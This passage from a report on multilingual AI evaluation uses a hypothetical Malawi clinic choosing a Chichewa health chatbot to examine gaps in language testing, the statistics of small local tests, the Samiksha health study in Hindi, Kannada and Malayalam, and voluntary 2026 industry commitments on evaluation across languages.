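Most of these tests concern requests that a model should refuse, but far more people will ask it something harmless and act on the reply. The tests don't measure whether that reply is sound. Samiksha covers health questions in a few Indian languages, but hardly anyone has measured whether models give sound medical advice in Chichewa or Tigrinya.

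### The remaining gaps by ability

| Ability | Languages tested | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| School maths and exam questions | Mostly well-resourced, with a few such as Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu | Harder reasoning in most languages of classes 0 and 1 |
| Code from instructions | 17 languages in BenchMAX, mostly well-resourced | Vague or lengthy requests, and nearly all low-resource languages |
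| Agents with many steps | Major languages such as Mandarin, Japanese, Turkish and Indonesian | Whether the gap grows where there is little text, and how agents cope with local websites |
| Transcribing and understanding speech | About 100 languages, from sentences read aloud | Spontaneous speech, noisy places and the newest models |
| Spoken conversation | Major European and Asian languages | Almost every low-resource language |
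| Long-form writing | 30 languages, through short exchanges between two copies of a model | Whether native readers would find a full page correct and natural |
| Following instructions | Mostly well-resourced | How often models do more or less than the user asked in low-resource languages |
| Factual accuracy | Major European languages for politics, and annotators' notes in ten languages | How often current models make false statements in low-resource languages |
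| Local knowledge | Languages with their own projects, especially in India and Africa | Whether failures come from missing knowledge or from the language |
| Dialects and mixed languages | A few cases, such as Cantonese and Hinglish | Most dialects, and speakers who switch language in mid-sentence |
| Harmful answers and needless refusals | Well-resourced languages, several South Asian ones and Swahili | Nearly all languages of classes 0 and 1, and most current models |
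| Safety of ordinary advice | A few Indian languages, for health | Medical, legal and financial advice in most other languages |

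## How are deployment decisions made when the score is missing?

Suppose a clinic in Malawi wants a chatbot that answers patients' health questions in Chichewa, but its staff find no published health test in the language. They can choose a model using scores from other tests, put a translation system between the patients and the model, write a small test of their own, or decide not to offer the chatbot in Chichewa. A small test usually gives them the best evidence, though even a good one can miss rare and dangerous answers.

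### Relying on scores from elsewhere

The easiest choice is the model with the best English score or the best multilingual average, but both are poor predictors of performance in a single language. Qwen3-32B has a higher average than Gemma 3 27B on MMLU-ProX, but Gemma does far better in Zulu, a Bantu language like Chichewa. A clinic serving Zulu speakers would have chosen the worse model if it had relied on the average.

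A score in a related language is better evidence if the model learned from similar amounts of text in both languages. Swahili and Chichewa are both Bantu languages, and Swahili has far more tests. But Swahili also has far more text online, so a model may do much better in it than in Chichewa.

The clinic could also use a system such as LITMUS (Re)Agent to predict the missing score. Its average error of 10.4 points is too large to tell apart models with similar scores, and Mittal and colleagues did not test it on health advice.

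Predictions also inherit the faults of published scores. The LITMUS benchmark, for example, checks predictions against a score of 10.7 out of 100 for GPT-4-Turbo on natural language inference in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya. If that score is the percentage of correct answers, it is far below the roughly 33% that guessing would usually get, so the marking program probably failed to parse many of the answers. A system that predicted 10.7 would then count as perfectly accurate, even though the score is weak evidence of how well GPT-4-Turbo understands Oromo.

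### Translating into English and back

The clinic could translate each Chichewa message into English, let the model answer in English and translate the answer back. The model would then work in its strongest language. The clinic might also find a published score for the translation system, since translation is the most common kind of test Uppadhyay and colleagues found for the languages with the least data.

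The drawback is that errors accumulate. Suppose each translation keeps the meaning 95% of the time and the English answer is sound 90% of the time. If these errors are independent, the patient gets a sound answer in

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.81,

or 81% of cases. These figures are invented, and 95% may be optimistic for the names of medicines or the everyday words people use for symptoms.

Health chatbots in India have already received questions that lost their meaning in this way. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* describes *Samiksha*, a community-built health test that drew partly on the logs of a working chatbot. One English question in those logs asks how to take "the shadow pill", probably a literal translation of Chhaya, a contraceptive in India's family planning programme whose name means "shadow" in Hindi. A model given only the English may fail to identify the medicine.

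Asking patients to confirm a back-translation might not catch this error, because "shadow pill" could translate back to the right name in Hindi and the patient would see nothing wrong. The native speakers who translated the chatbot's questions into Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam also struggled with this one because it required specialist knowledge.

### How much can 200 questions show?

For a local test, health workers or patients write questions in Chichewa, and people who speak the language judge the answers. The main statistical limit is the number of questions. Suppose a model would answer 70% of all such questions acceptably. In a random sample of 200, the standard error of its score is

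√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 6.4 points either way. The mean absolute error, which is how far the score would be off on average, is smaller:

3.2 × √(2 ÷ π) = 2.6 points.

This can be set against the 10.4 points for predicted scores. Mittal and colleagues don't make the comparison, but it follows from the standard formula for sampling error. A test whose sampling error averages 10.4 points needs only

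0.70 × 0.30 × (2 ÷ π) ÷ 0.104² = 12 questions.

| Questions | 95% margin, in points | Mean absolute error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25.9 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 12.7 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| 400 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

On these assumptions, a dozen good questions are about as informative as a typical prediction, and fifty halve the error. The calculation treats every score as a percentage correct, but some of the scores Mittal and colleagues used are on other scales, such as BLEU. The 10.4 is also an average over six tasks with very different errors.

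The calculation also ignores flaws in the test, which a larger sample does not fix. If graders wrongly accept ten of the 200 answers, the score rises by five points, nearly as much as the margin of error. And if the questions differ from the ones patients ask, the clinic's score measures the wrong task, even if it is precise.

Choosing between two models takes more questions than judging one. If the true rates are 70% and 75% and each model answers a separate set of 200 questions, the 95% margin on the difference is about 8.7 points. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows that margin, but 200 questions will often fail to separate two good models. In that case, the clinic can reasonably choose the cheaper model.

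Dangerous answers are harder to rule out. Suppose 1.5% of a model's answers would harm a patient who followed them. The chance that a test of 200 questions contains none of these answers is

0.985²⁰⁰ = 0.05, or 5%.

If the test finds no dangerous answers, the clinic can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.5%. A chatbot that answers 1,000 questions a month could pass and still give as many as 15 dangerous answers in that time. The clinic would need another safeguard, such as sending any message about chest pain, bleeding or a baby's fever straight to a nurse.

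### What the Indian health test found

The data company Karya, the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project and Microsoft Research India ran a more thorough local test, called Samiksha, between June and August 2025. They first interviewed five health organisations, four of which had already deployed chatbots, about what people ask and what makes an answer useful. Fifteen native speakers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, then wrote 270 questions per language. The questions cover eight subjects, including maternal health, chronic illness and the care of older relatives, plus a category for everything else.

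Many of the questions combine medicine with family life and local beliefs. One person with diabetes asks in Kannada for another way to control it because they don't feel like taking tablets. Another asks in Hindi what the family should do when older women at home want a newborn breastfed at once but hospital doctors prevent it. A third asks whether papaya leaves help against dengue.

Standard medical benchmarks would miss most of this. MedMCQA, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and its Indian-language version is a translation. These questions can test whether a model can identify which drug treats diabetes, but not how it responds to someone who would rather not take that drug. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) notes that tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in parts of the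 West, so a health test translated from English may leave out what Indian patients want to know about it. *HEALTH-PARIKSHA* (2024), an earlier test of models for Indian health chatbots, also warns that patients may phrase questions in "hyperlocal" ways.

Twenty-three native speakers, including 12 of the question writers, rated answers from Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-405B and the Indian model Sarvam-M for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They also chose the better of two answers. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M also performed both tasks as LLM judges.

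People and LLM judges agreed that Llama was weaker than Qwen3 and Sarvam-M. But people preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M, and they disagreed most in Kannada. A clinic that let GPT-4o decide would have picked a model that Kannada speakers liked less. The team also used Sarvam-M as a judge, partly to see whether it would favour itself, but it preferred Qwen3. The LLM judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, whereas people marked answers down for missing information and subtle factual errors.

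The ratings are weaker evidence about medical accuracy, because the native speakers were not acting as medical experts. The team asked them only whether the information seemed trustworthy, and they found even this hard to judge. A clinic that copied the method would need native speakers to judge whether patients would understand the answers, and clinicians to check the answers for safety.

The question writers were also younger and better educated than many patients. They were between 19 and 36, 14 of the 15 had studied at university, and all used chatbots regularly. Their questions tended to be less urgent than the questions people ask in practice. The team had hoped to add 260 real questions per language from the chatbot logs, but left them out of the evaluation because many didn't make sense outside the original conversation.

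Each model also gave a single reply to each question. The health organisations had said that a good chatbot should begin by asking for details the patient left out, and a one-reply test can't reward this properly. The clinic could include some longer conversations, but judging them takes more time.

The wages for such a test are modest. Karya paid 10 rupees for each question and 20 rupees for each judging task. If one task covers all the ratings for one answer, then 200 questions, with three people rating each answer from three models, would cost

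(200 × 10) + (200 × 3 × 3 × 20) = 38,000 rupees,

or a little over $400 at about 90 rupees to the dollar. Clinicians, training and coordination would add to this, probably by several times the original amount, and wages in Malawi may differ. The coordination matters, because the writers found the task difficult at first and improved after individual tutoring. The examples they received also influenced them. One about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites.

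### What happens if the clinic leaves the language out?

If the test goes badly, or nobody can run one, the clinic may decide not to offer the chatbot in Chichewa. This prevents the chatbot from giving patients wrong answers in Chichewa. But patients who don't read English get no help from it, and some may turn to a general chatbot that the clinic hasn't checked.

According to the Indian health organisations, this loss matters because a chatbot lets people ask about sexual health without embarrassment and can give early advice to those who put off seeing a doctor because of the cost. The loss can also be small, as with one organisation's chatbot that attracted few users because the health workers it was meant for preferred to ask colleagues or search the web.

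Poor performance in local languages may already be reducing the use of AI across whole countries. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the effect of language from income and other differences between countries. It estimates that the share of people who use AI is about 20% lower in countries with low-resource languages than it would otherwise be. For example, if 10% of the population would otherwise use AI, about 8% do. Comparisons between countries can't prove that poor performance in the local language is the cause, but the estimate is consistent with that explanation.

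Language is only one of several obstacles to chatbot use. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries in May 2025. In low-income countries, five gigabytes of mobile data cost more than 15% of the average person's budget, and few people have basic digital skills. A Chichewa chatbot that answers perfectly might still have few users if it uses a lot of mobile data.

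The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, an August 2026 blog post by Mahler, compares the number of speakers of each language with the number of web addresses in that language. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers. Despite its title, the post doesn't measure how well any model performs, so it gives the clinic little help in choosing one.

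Mahler infers from the amount of text available that AI models often lack the accuracy to be useful in such places. The inference is plausible, but it doesn't give the clinic an accuracy figure for Chichewa. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that countries must adapt imported AI tools to local languages.

The clinic could offer a limited service that provides appointment reminders and vaccination dates in Chichewa, using text its staff have written, and passes medical questions to a nurse. With patients' consent, the clinic could later use their questions as its test.

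### What have companies promised to test?

Two international promises from 2026 could eventually give the clinic more evidence. India's technology minister announced the first, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, at a global AI summit on 19 February. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), the participants include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, as well as Indian companies such as Sarvam.

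The two New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments cover data on how people use AI and evaluation across languages and cultures. Under the second, companies are to work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for underrepresented languages. The wording in IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) lets companies choose their tools and methods, and doesn't specify which languages to test, how many questions to use or what score is good enough.

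The commitments are voluntary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that having any commitments was a good sign and that he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Bhatia and colleagues call the evaluation commitment the first of its kind but fear that it could become a "box-checking exercise". They want independent groups to run tests, and they want companies to publish detailed results regularly.

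The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. The only deadline it mentions, the next summit in 2027, is for the data on AI use. Without a similar deadline for evaluation, it will be hard to tell whether a company has broken its promise or is just slow.

Some work has followed. Anthropic announced locally relevant evaluations with Karya and two other Indian organisations around the time of the summit. In July, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published guidance titled *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). It covers whether models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks, and it contains no new test results.

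Parts of the guidance would suit a health test as well. It advises developers to report results separately for each language and to check an LLM judge in every language before relying on it. It also suggests dividing languages into three tiers:

- high-priority languages, in which models should have their full capabilities
- additional languages, with basic capabilities
- low-resource languages, with a minimum level of safety and some investment in research.

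Chichewa would probably fall into the lowest tier. A company could therefore follow the guidance closely and still never test health advice in Chichewa.

The second promise dates from 21 September 2026, when 60 organisations set a five-year goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to use AI in their own language and voice (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, Karya and the African research network Masakhane. Meta and Cohere, which joined the New Delhi commitments, are not on the list.

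The full statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, goes further than the New Delhi wording in one respect. It says the effort needs to "set benchmarks, and ensure model-makers use them". But it doesn't explain how the signatories would ensure this and contains no enforcement terms. Evaluation is one of four areas of work, under the heading "Tracking progress honestly", but the statement again lists no languages and sets no minimum standard.

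The goal of people using AI in their own language could also be read to include someone who speaks to a chatbot in Chichewa and gets a fluent but wrong answer. The statement does say that AI should work well enough for people to accomplish what matters to them, so the benchmarks will have to define "well enough" for tasks such as health advice. The signatories plan to work out the coalition's structure and governance over the coming year, and it is too early to judge the results.

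Neither promise entitles the clinic to a test result. National rules on health services, medical devices or language access may impose other duties, which the clinic would have to check before launch. Its contract with the supplier could also require results on health questions in Chichewa, a description of who wrote the questions and judged the answers, and a new test whenever the supplier changes the model.
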